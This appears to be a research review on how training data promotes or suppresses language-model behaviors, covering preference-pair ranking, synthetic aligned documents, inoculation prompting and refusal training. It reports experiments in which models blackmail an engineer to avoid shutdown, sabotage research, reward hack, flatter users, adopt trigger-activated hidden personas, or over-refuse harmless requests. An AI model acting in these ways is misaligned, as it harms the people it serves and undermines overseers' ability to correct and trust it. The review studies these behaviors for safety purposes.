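Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model acting as a judge. The cheapest ranking also worked best for deleting 30,000 pairs, although the other methods did better for the smallest deletions. Deleting or switching pairs slightly increased over-refusal, and switching also slightly lowered scores on math problems. Only pairs at the top of the ranking were changed, so the experiment didn't test whether removing the lowest-ranked pairs would make the model more harmful.

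#### Why switching does more

Deleting a preference pair removes its effect on a behavior, while switching its labels reverses that effect. If a pair contributes +1 to harmful compliance, deleting it leaves 0 and switching it leaves −1, so for small changes, switching should change the behavior twice as much as deleting. Switching also keeps the prompt and changes which answer the model learns to favor, much as response rewriting does.

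The actual gain was smaller than that, from 63% to 78%. One reason is that deletion alone had already removed most of the behavior, and the rate can't fall below zero. Many of the 30,000 pairs (about 8% of the dataset) also probably had little to do with harmful requests, and switching those mostly teaches the model to prefer worse answers, which could explain the lower math scores.

*PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for training on unreliable preference labels, makes a similar case for switching. It reverses pairs whose labels are probably wrong rather than deleting them, because a mislabeled pair still contains useful information. Disabling this reversal was one of the two changes that hurt its results most. But switching is only appropriate when the label is wrong about the trait and the rejected answer is otherwise acceptable.

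### Forecasting what preference tuning will change

Goodfire later extended the idea from one known behavior to anything a preference dataset might teach. Its announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), describes a method for predicting which behaviors preference tuning will amplify or suppress. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts such as religion or refusal. It groups features that tend to be active together. For each preference pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active in the preferred answer but not the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The average over a group is the pair's score for that concept. A positive score predicts that training will promote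 the concept, and a negative score predicts suppression. The method also compares pairs on similar topics with the rest of the data, so that a general difference, such as length, isn't mistaken for a specific lesson.

To test the forecasts, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs. They sampled answers from the model before and after preference tuning and measured how much each group of features changed. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (an R² of 0.9). Forecasts for particular kinds of prompts were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58. Many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects are small and hard to measure.

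The figure of 0.9 is impressive, but it describes changes in internal features on prompts from the training set, not rates of misbehavior on new prompts. Goodfire's announcement uses it to support the broader claim of predicting "behaviors". Predictions could also achieve a high R² largely by capturing a few large changes, perhaps in formatting, and still miss a rare but dangerous one.

#### The safety case study

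One forecast was that Dolci would weaken refusals. In some of its pairs, the rejected answer refuses a harmful request, and the preferred answer complies because the request is set in fiction, such as a world where "all real-world ethics are thrown out the window". After preference tuning, models from 7 to 70 billion parameters did refuse harmful requests less often.

Bhalla and colleagues compared several remedies, including filtering, which removed pairs that taught compliance, and reward shaping, which kept the pairs but adjusted each answer's reward according to how strongly the answer expressed a concept. Only reward shaping made the model refuse more harmful requests fairly consistently without also refusing more harmless ones, while keeping most of the accuracy gained from preference tuning. They explain that filtering can only stop the data from teaching a behavior, whereas a strong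 enough reward adjustment can teach the opposite.

Forecasting a problem didn't always make it fixable. Preference tuning taught the model to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, and none of the remedies reliably reversed this. Sycophancy in general was already high before preference tuning, and even very strong reward shaping couldn't bring it below that level. Dolci contained few pairs that differed clearly in sycophancy, and a preference dataset can't do much to suppress a trait that its preferred and rejected answers show equally.

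#### Tests by outside researchers

Goodfire developed these methods, ran the tests described above, and is building the forecasting tools into a commercial product. In the strongest check of its own methods, it added answers mentioning goblins to the training data, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses. The method identified the planted concept, and the remedies made the model mention goblins much less often. But a planted concept with distinctive words is easier to find than most accidental ones.

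Outside researchers have tested the ranking method, but not the forecasts, with mixed results. Rosser and Lee removed half of the examples from a dataset in which half the examples were harmful and which had caused emergent misalignment. Misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 13.9% when they removed examples at random, to 6.1% when they ranked examples by a method adapted from Goodfire's, and to 2.7% when they ranked them with a probe. For most traits learned from ordinary fine-tuning data, such as bold formatting, neither method reliably beat random removal.

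Blank and colleagues used Xiao and Aranguri's method to remove up to 60,000 pairs from the OLMo 3 preference data, with little effect on how often the trained model gave in to objections. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. The behavior of the models that wrote the answers predicted this rate better. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of writer models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. For a trait like this, a developer could test the writers before generating any pairs.

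## Can documents be written and added to suppress misbehavior?

Developers can write documents that suppress misbehavior when added to the training data. In some experiments the reduction was large, and it often extended to situations the documents didn't describe. But the evidence comes from small models and from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the documents gave no protection when later training included bad examples.

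### Documents about well-behaved AI

The best-controlled evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who trained models from scratch and varied little except the text about AI. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 two-choice questions for their test, basing 2,671 on articles, blog posts and podcast transcripts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook. For each article-based question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action. The documents include the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative, and they imitate research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction.

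The team also made a matching set in which the AI takes the misaligned action. The textbook questions have no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after fine-tuning and preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
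| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Aligned documents in a short extra stage | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned documents in a short extra stage | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |

Adding aligned documents worked much better than filtering, but the filter was crude. It removed any document containing a term such as "transformer" or the name of an AI company, and any that mentioned a robot or an AI together with a word such as "dangerous". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The filtered model therefore knew little about AI of any kind, and the experiment can't show what would happen if a developer removed only the stories about AI behaving badly.

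The documents also worked when the team added them late, in a short extra stage after midtraining. This stage used about 500 million tokens of documents, a tenth of the amount in the full version. After fine-tuning and preference tuning, the two models misbehaved at similar rates. A developer could therefore train an existing model on such documents without pretraining it again.

Post-training lowered the baseline's rate of misaligned actions but raised the rates of the models trained on aligned documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that the safety examples in post-training were a poor match for the documents, because the examples mostly cover misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the documents cover deception and power-seeking. The baseline still chose the misaligned action much more often when the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, at 34% of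 the time compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned documents throughout. Another round of fine-tuning, on multiple-choice questions and Python code, barely changed the rates.

The model that saw misaligned documents throughout training ended up less misaligned after post-training than the baseline. Misaligned documents added late had no such benefit. The reason is unclear, but early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to train away later, as some work on toxic text suggests.

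The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% for the model trained on aligned documents throughout, and to 47% for the two models trained on them late. It also fell to 46% for the model trained on misaligned documents throughout, so the aligned content doesn't seem to have caused the drop. The cause could be the added synthetic text or chance, since the team could afford only one run of each kind.

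#### Limits of the multiple-choice test

A model that picks at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the baseline's 45% may reflect random choice more than a tendency to misbehave. The baseline also favored one answer position more than the other base models did. The team asked every question in both orders, so this bias pulls the rate toward 50%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models responding more to the content of the answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the late misaligned documents pushed the rate far above 50%.

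Recognizing the better of two written answers is also easier than behaving well. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when answering as a helpful assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would, so the aligned option is evidently obvious to a capable model. A small model could do well by learning that AI systems in such stories pick the responsible-sounding option. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for tests in which they would have to act.

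The scores do rise when a model misbehaves. The team fine-tuned its four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, which causes emergent misalignment. All four then chose far more misaligned actions, including the one trained on aligned documents, and none was consistently more resistant. The documents changed the model's default behavior, but a small amount of bad fine-tuning data was enough to override that change.

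Ordinary training can also produce low rates of misaligned actions. OLMo 2 7B, an open model that was not trained on these documents, chose the misaligned action 7.7% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. It is a more capable model, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the documents, but it suggests that better post-training could provide some of the same benefit.

### Documents about Claude's character

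Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's models in scenarios where the models could take actions. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer plans to shut it down. It also finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair, and the test measures how often the model blackmails the engineer. Two other scenarios give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

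Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes failed these tests. Kutasov and colleagues think this was mainly because safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text, in which AIs in dramatic stories often behave badly.

The team tried to change those expectations by training base models on synthetic documents and then on a small set of ordinary chats. The first documents were 14 million tokens of obviously fictional stories. In each, an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or resembled the tests, but the models trained on them misbehaved significantly less.

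A larger mixture, which combined stories with documents that discuss the constitution directly, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 of the stories show an AI with good "mental health", for example by narrating how it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these to the other documents lowered misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

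A blackmail rate of 19% is still high, but the documents were only one part of the training. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on harmful requests, and the model kept improving.

Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels to include a loyal AI companion, but these were far less effective than documents based on the test scenarios. The AI was often a minor character, and much of the text was scenery and plot. Anthropic's stories explain the AI's decisions, and its models are much more capable. Either difference could explain why Anthropic's stories worked better.

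#### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried a more direct approach, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the tests and keeping only responses in which the assistant behaved well. This worked surprisingly badly. The table shows the average rate of misbehavior across the three tests.

| Fine-tuning examples | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
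| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior and better reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The team wanted better reasoning in the responses, so it generated them with an extra instruction, such as one describing opposition to deception, and removed the instruction before training. Responses generated this way more often discussed the assistant's values instead of merely ignoring the temptation.

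In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the examples look quite different from the tests. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the tests. It also led to better results on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior, where training on the test-like dilemmas had brought no improvement.

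The team's explanation is that examples close to a test teach the right action for one recognizable kind of situation, while advice teaches principles that apply elsewhere. The quality of the answers clearly mattered, since misbehavior rose from about 1% to 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution. But good reasoning can't fully explain the audit results, because the larger set of similar dilemmas also contained good reasoning. The range of situations probably matters too.

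Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on dilemmas like these, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the gap. Still, once a developer has trained a model on a test's own scenarios, a low score on that test is only weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

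### Documents about reward hacking

The documents that Hu and colleagues used to discourage reward hacking contain no demonstrations of how to act. A second set, meant to encourage reward hacking, describes a Claude that often does it. The table shows how often two models reward hacked after training on each set.

| Model | No documents | Discouraging documents | Encouraging documents |
|---|---|---|---|
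| Largest model in a series | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The discouraging documents removed 25% to 30% of the reward hacking, while the encouraging ones nearly doubled it. The team used a lot of text, 92 million tokens of discouraging documents repeated three times. These documents reduced reward hacking in every model except the smallest, which often failed to stay on task.

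The discouraging documents also affected a related behavior. After a short round of training that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on them was less likely to adapt its political answers to the user's views.

More realistic post-training weakened these effects. The reduction in reward hacking survived reinforcement learning but disappeared after supervised fine-tuning on conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning overwrites more because it trains on answers from other sources, while reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers. The effects that Tice and colleagues found survived supervised fine-tuning, but they tested the model on situations that their fine-tuning data hardly covered.

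### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have useful training data that also demonstrates something unwanted, such as working code that cheats on its tests. Inoculation prompting keeps the answers in this data but edits the prompts to ask for the unwanted behavior. After training, the developer leaves out that request, and the model misbehaves less than if it had trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. Response rewriting does the reverse, keeping the prompts and changing the answers.

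Two teams published this method under the name "inoculation prompting" in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers in capitalized Spanish. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals. They also prevented most emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, by telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant".

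Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated by working only for the visible test. When the training prompts asked for such solutions, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than before training. The technique also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

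The instruction in an inoculated example makes the example promote misbehavior less than the same answer would without the instruction. In most cases, this doesn't make the example suppressive in the sense used here, because a model that never saw the answer might misbehave even less.

#### Why asking for the behavior helps

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to. Training has to close a gap of 99 percentage points without the instruction and 5 with it, so the push toward Spanish is about twenty times weaker with the instruction. The capital letters are unexpected with or without the instruction, so the model still learns them.

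Several results support this account. Irrelevant instructions did little in either study, so just changing the prompt between training and testing isn't enough. In four of the five comparisons by Wichers and colleagues, instructions that brought out the bad behavior more strongly before training worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea more directly by first teaching a model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, which it had not done before the model learned the association. A matching test with an assistant named Alice, who writes in capitals, gave a weaker result.

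Kutasov and colleagues report the opposite effect. Putting an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training reduced misbehavior more than training on such answers alone. The same reasoning explains this result, because the instruction makes a good answer less probable under the model, so training on that answer changes the model more.

This explanation is incomplete. In the fifth comparison, none of the instructions made the Qwen model cheat before training, yet they still worked. An instruction may raise the probability of the cheating answers without making the model write them, but Wichers and colleagues didn't show this. Small changes in wording also had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

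#### What brings the behavior back

An inoculated model has often learned to misbehave under certain conditions, and prompts like those used in training can bring the behavior back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless examples. The model adopted the persona when a question used a special format, and gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most training runs. But when the team included that instruction in the test, the rate rose to almost 100%.

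The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates that varied greatly between runs. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up token to mark bad examples, and negating the instruction often triggered the misbehavior there too. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that restore the most misbehavior produce internal activations closest to those of the inoculation prompt. Comparing activations predicted this better than comparing the text alone.

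Training a model on its own answers, called on-policy training, reduces the problem, though not in every model tested. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the same prompt later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. The opposite instruction no longer had any effect.

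Diluting bad data can hide misbehavior in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when asked to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with only 20% insecure code in the data. A low rate on standard questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a behavior, including when the model was trained on added documents.

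### When condemnation teaches the behavior

Inoculation and Enkhbayar's method both combine bad code with a statement that something is wrong with it. Inoculation has succeeded, but Enkhbayar's model learned to write insecure code from examples full of warnings. In inoculation, the statement is in the prompt, and the developer removes it before using the model. Enkhbayar's warnings were part of the answers, so the model learned to produce them along with the code.

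Documents that deny a behavior can also promote a related one. Hu and colleagues found that such documents increased reasoning about reward, though in Haiku the increase was small, from 0.1% to 0.3% of responses. Some of the documents presented obedience as the best way to maximize reward, which discouraged the behavior but gave the model a motive that might lead to it in another situation.

Documents that mention misbehavior can still reduce it. The aligned documents that Tice and colleagues used greatly reduced misaligned choices, and many of them describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it. These descriptions show what the AI does instead, which gives the model another response to learn for the same situation, while a bare denial doesn't. The tests with negated prompts also suggest that models can react more to the words of a denied claim than to the "never" in front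 of them, although these tests concern prompts and not training documents.

These results suggest that a disapproving text is most likely to promote a behavior when it contains a full example for the model to reproduce or gives a reason for the behavior, and most likely to suppress it when it shows an AI in the same situation doing something else. None of these experiments tests this directly by comparing condemnation, neutral description and a good alternative for the same behavior.

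### Facts, personas or imitation

Researchers have three main explanations for why documents about AI change a model's behavior. The model may learn facts about itself, such as "Claude doesn't cheat", and act on them. It may learn what kind of character, or persona, an AI assistant is and behave like that character. Or it may just imitate examples that resemble the current situation.

Imitation alone can't explain the results of Hu and colleagues, whose documents contain no examples to copy. It also doesn't explain why training Claude on advice to users improved its own conduct more efficiently than training it on demonstrations of that conduct. But resemblance to the test scenarios does seem to matter in small models, where documents based on those scenarios worked much better than stories about AI in general.

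The evidence that models learn facts comes mainly from Anthropic. When Kutasov and colleagues turned their documents about the constitution into chats, the models remembered the content less well. Models that recalled more of it also blackmailed less often. This correlation is only suggestive, because the models with better recall had often trained on more documents of every kind. The effect of the fictional stories is harder to explain as fact learning, since they weren't presented as descriptions of a real AI.

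A persona would explain the effect of the stories, and it also fits a result from Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on harmless but unusual tastes in art and music, such as out-of-tune recorder solos, and it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Telling the model during training that it was malicious largely prevented this. The data contained no bad acts to imitate and no facts about malice, so the model may have inferred an unpleasant character from the odd tastes.

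If behavior depends on a persona, it should also depend on which character the model is playing. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research far more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answers differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe. Dubiński and colleagues describe their models as having "conditional personas" that depend on small cues in the prompt. But the name effect doesn't separate these two explanations, because a model that had learned facts about Claude would also behave differently under another name.

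The personality tests that Tice and colleagues ran don't fully fit the persona account, because they suggest that any improvement the documents made to the model's character was narrow. Before post-training, the model trained on aligned documents scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy, as expected, but its scores on broader traits such as agreeableness hardly changed. Post-training then removed most of the differences in the negative traits, but the gap in misaligned choices remained.

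To separate the explanations, researchers could attach good behavior to an unfamiliar name, then test the model both under that name and as an ordinary AI assistant. Tice and colleagues came close to this by training a model on 28,872 stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special token. When told that it was this character, the model made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline, which is some evidence that it had learned a persona that a prompt can select. But discussion of AI had also been filtered out of its training data, which by itself lowers the rate of misaligned choices. For a fairer comparison, the team suggests generating stories about the special character from the same scenarios as the main documents.

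## Is refusal training a case of suppressive data?

Refusal training is a clear case of suppressive data. Developers train the model on examples in which a harmful request gets an answer such as "I can't help with that", and the model then complies with fewer harmful requests. A few hundred examples are often enough to produce this effect. But refusal examples also make the model decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and later fine-tuning can undo much of their effect.

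### How a refusal suppresses an answer

The target behavior here is complying with a harmful request. An example that pairs such a request with a refusal makes refusing more likely and complying less likely. A study that looks for examples that promote refusal is therefore also looking for examples that suppress compliance.

Suppose a model can only comply or refuse, and training raises the logit for refusing by 4, relative to the logit for complying, on the training prompts. On another prompt, the change is 4 times K, the factor in Ren and Sutherland's formula for how much of a training step carries over. The values of K and the starting probabilities in the table are invented.

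| Prompt | K | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request in the training set | 1 | 10% | 86% |
| A different harmful request | 0.9 | 10% | 80% |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | 0.7 | 2% | 25% |
| "What happens when a hurricane forms?" | 0.1 | 2% | 3% |

The same training suppresses harmful answers to the first two prompts and a helpful answer to the third, which is about stopping a computer program. It hardly affects the answer to the question about hurricanes.

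*Discern Truth from Falsehood* estimated K during refusal training for harmful prompts, harmless prompts that sound harmful, and ordinary prompts. K between the first two groups stayed high throughout, so refusal training didn't teach the model to tell them apart. The paper then added a stage before refusal training that pushed the model's activations for these two groups apart. This reduced over-refusal, which supports the idea that the similarity between the groups causes it.

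Influence scores can have the wrong sign for refusals, as they did in the DATE-LM benchmark. Retraining is the better test, and several teams have done it.

### How few examples are enough

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that a few hundred safety examples, or 3% of the fine-tuning data, made Llama models substantially safer. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of different amounts of safety data. It fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples plus a random selection of safety examples from the 2023 study. The harm score in the table runs from 0 to 4.

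| Safety examples added | Average harm score | Unsafe responses on a harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1% |

As a group, the added examples suppress harmful answers, but the returns diminish quickly. Going from 150 examples to 250 lowered the harm score by 0.53, while going from 500 to 1,000 lowered it by only 0.07. We would expect this if the gap G in Ren and Sutherland's formula closes as the model learns to refuse.

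Pham and colleagues also compared four kinds of safety example, adding 50 of one kind at a time. Refusals of harmful requests worked better than the other three kinds: safe but compliant answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. With 100 examples, the best selection method lowered the harm score by 41%, compared with 22% for random selection. But that method was run only once for each number of examples, and it did slightly worse with 150 than with 100.

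More recent work has used fewer examples with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) selected 700 examples from a set of 40,000 and got about the same safety as with the whole set. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on ten examples. Its rate of safe responses, averaged over three benchmarks, rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on which dataset the ten examples came from.

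Ten examples can't teach a model which requests are dangerous. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has, and the history of s1.1-7B supports this. The model was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave safe responses 83% of the time on the same benchmarks, so the ten examples may largely have restored its earlier behavior. Those ten examples were also the entire training set, whereas Pham and colleagues mixed their 50 examples with 20,000 ordinary ones and saw little effect. I therefore wouldn't take ten as a general figure.

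### The one behavior that filtering removed

If refusal depends on refusal examples, a model trained without them should refuse less. Rosser and Lee tested this for refusal and six other behaviors:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid

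They started from the midtrained version of OLMo 3 7B and fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the published fine-tuning data. To save compute, they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. For each behavior, they ranked the examples using EK-FAC, a probe, other activation-based scores, and a language model that judged each example's likely effect. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random. They tested each behavior with its own set of 100 questions.

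For most behaviors, targeted removal was no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use such phrases any less. After the team deleted the bold markers from the training data, the model used bold text in as many answers as before. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had hardly learned to act as an assistant.

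Refusal was the exception, since removing the examples ranked highest for it made the model refuse less. Training on coding problems alone brought out the other behaviors, some of them more weakly, but didn't increase refusal. Adding the top 25% of the examples flagged by the judge or the probe to the coding data brought refusal back, to a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10%. This is good evidence that something in the flagged examples causes refusal, although a quarter of the dataset must contain much besides refusals.

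#### A check on the methods

Filtering could have failed because the attribution methods don't work. To check, Rosser and Lee used the half-harmful dataset described earlier, which combines 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed half the data.

| Method | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
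| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation-based scores | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The judge did best, which isn't surprising because bad financial advice is easy to recognize. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky advice than the activation-based scores did, but lowered misalignment much less. Either it missed the examples that mattered most or some of the difference is chance. The check shows that most of these methods can find a cause concentrated in one kind of text, but not that they could find one spread thinly over a whole dataset.

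#### Why refusal is different

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that fine-tuning mostly brought out the other behaviors instead of teaching them. OLMo 3's midtraining data already includes instructions and reasoning traces, so the model may have learned an assistant persona that includes many of these behaviors. Any fine-tuning that makes the model act as an assistant would then bring them out together, even if the fine-tuning data is all code.

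To test this, they started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," a common opening, and did no fine-tuning. This moved most behaviors toward the fine-tuned model's levels but didn't increase refusal. In another test, they cut off the published fine-tuned model's answers just before a behavior appeared and had both models continue them. Most of the behaviors also appeared in the midtrained model's continuations, but refusal and validating feelings seemed to be new in the fine-tuned model.

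Filtering doesn't always remove a behavior that fine-tuning teaches, since it still couldn't reliably remove validating feelings. The concentration of relevant examples probably matters too. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), 89,642 of the 2,268,468 prompts in the full fine-tuning set, or about 4%, come from safety datasets. A sample of 25,000 would contain about 1,000 of these, and not all of them call for a refusal. Removing the top 2,500 examples could therefore eliminate nearly all the refusals. Removal probably has to be that thorough, because it takes so few refusals to train the behavior.

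The experiment only roughly approximated real fine-tuning. Only 49% of the resulting model's responses counted as usable answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the published model. When the team started from a checkpoint from before midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. Filtering may therefore work better if developers do it before the assistant persona has formed.

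### Tracing refusal to single training pairs

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which parts of a model's refusal behavior each training pair changes. They first built a simple linear model of when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses. Its inputs are 75 features from a sparse autoencoder, such as one that responds to requests for violent scenes, and its output is the log-probability of "I can't". The weights are

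W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where X holds the feature activations for several thousand test prompts, Y holds the log-probabilities of refusing them, and λ is a constant that keeps the weights small. A positive weight means that the feature goes with refusal.

The team then simulated one training step on each of 200 pairs and estimated how W would change. Half the pairs were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests with helpful answers. A step can change W by changing the features (X) or how likely the model is to refuse (Y). For a feature that responds to generalizations about religious and ethnic groups, both kinds of pair changed X about equally, but the refusals changed Y more.

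Their overall influence score uses a different sign convention from the one here. It is positive when a pair strengthens the weights the model already has, including those that favor compliance, so a negative score doesn't mean the pair suppresses refusal.

Single pairs often affected unrelated features. One pair contains a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it pushed the feature for violent scenes toward refusal, but it did the same to features for stereotypes about protected groups and for trivia and everyday productivity questions. It also pushed a feature for copyright questions toward compliance. These changes are in a rough approximation of the model, which predicted refusals correctly only 64% to 70% of the time, 2 to 14 points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

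Retraining gives more direct evidence. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all 200 pairs and on two subsets that left out pairs that mainly affected the wrong features. An automatic rule chose which pairs to drop for one subset, and human raters used the attribution results to choose them for the other. The counts below are calculated from the published scores on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

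| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Without pairs dropped by the rule | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Without pairs dropped by raters | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

A hundred refusals were enough to suppress most of the remaining harmful answers, but the model also refused over a third of the harmless prompts. Training on only the pairs the raters kept gave accuracy 4.5 points higher than training on the full set, almost entirely because it reduced over-refusal. Accuracy was still slightly below the original model's. The team didn't compare this with dropping pairs at random, and they trained each version only once. If the raters dropped mostly refusals, the smaller share of refusals could explain the gain.

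### Over-refusal as the cost of a broad target

Developers use refusal training to suppress harmful answers, but a model can respond to any prompt with "I can't help with that." Which prompts it learns to refuse depends on what the training prompts have in common, including harmless wording.

Training a model to refuse a request for help creating a fake testimonial video may also teach it to refuse other prompts that contain "Can you help me" or ask for a video. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the idea by having GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts into harmless ones that kept as much of the original content as possible. After refusal training mixed with ordinary data, a Llama 3 model's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 4% to 71%. The trained model refused 45% of looser rewordings.

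Adding more refusals without reasons makes the problem worse. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each answer in a safety dataset into the refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons for it. They fine-tuned base models on the refusals, the reasons, or both, together with 1,024 ordinary examples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training answers | Safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests on XSTest answered |
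|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 256 | 3% | 48% |
| Refusal only | 2,048 | 1% | 16% |
| Refusal and reasons | 256 | 2% | 39% |
| Refusal and reasons | 2,048 | 0% | 35% |
| Reasons only | 256 | 2% | 71% |
| Reasons only | 2,048 | 2% | 70% |

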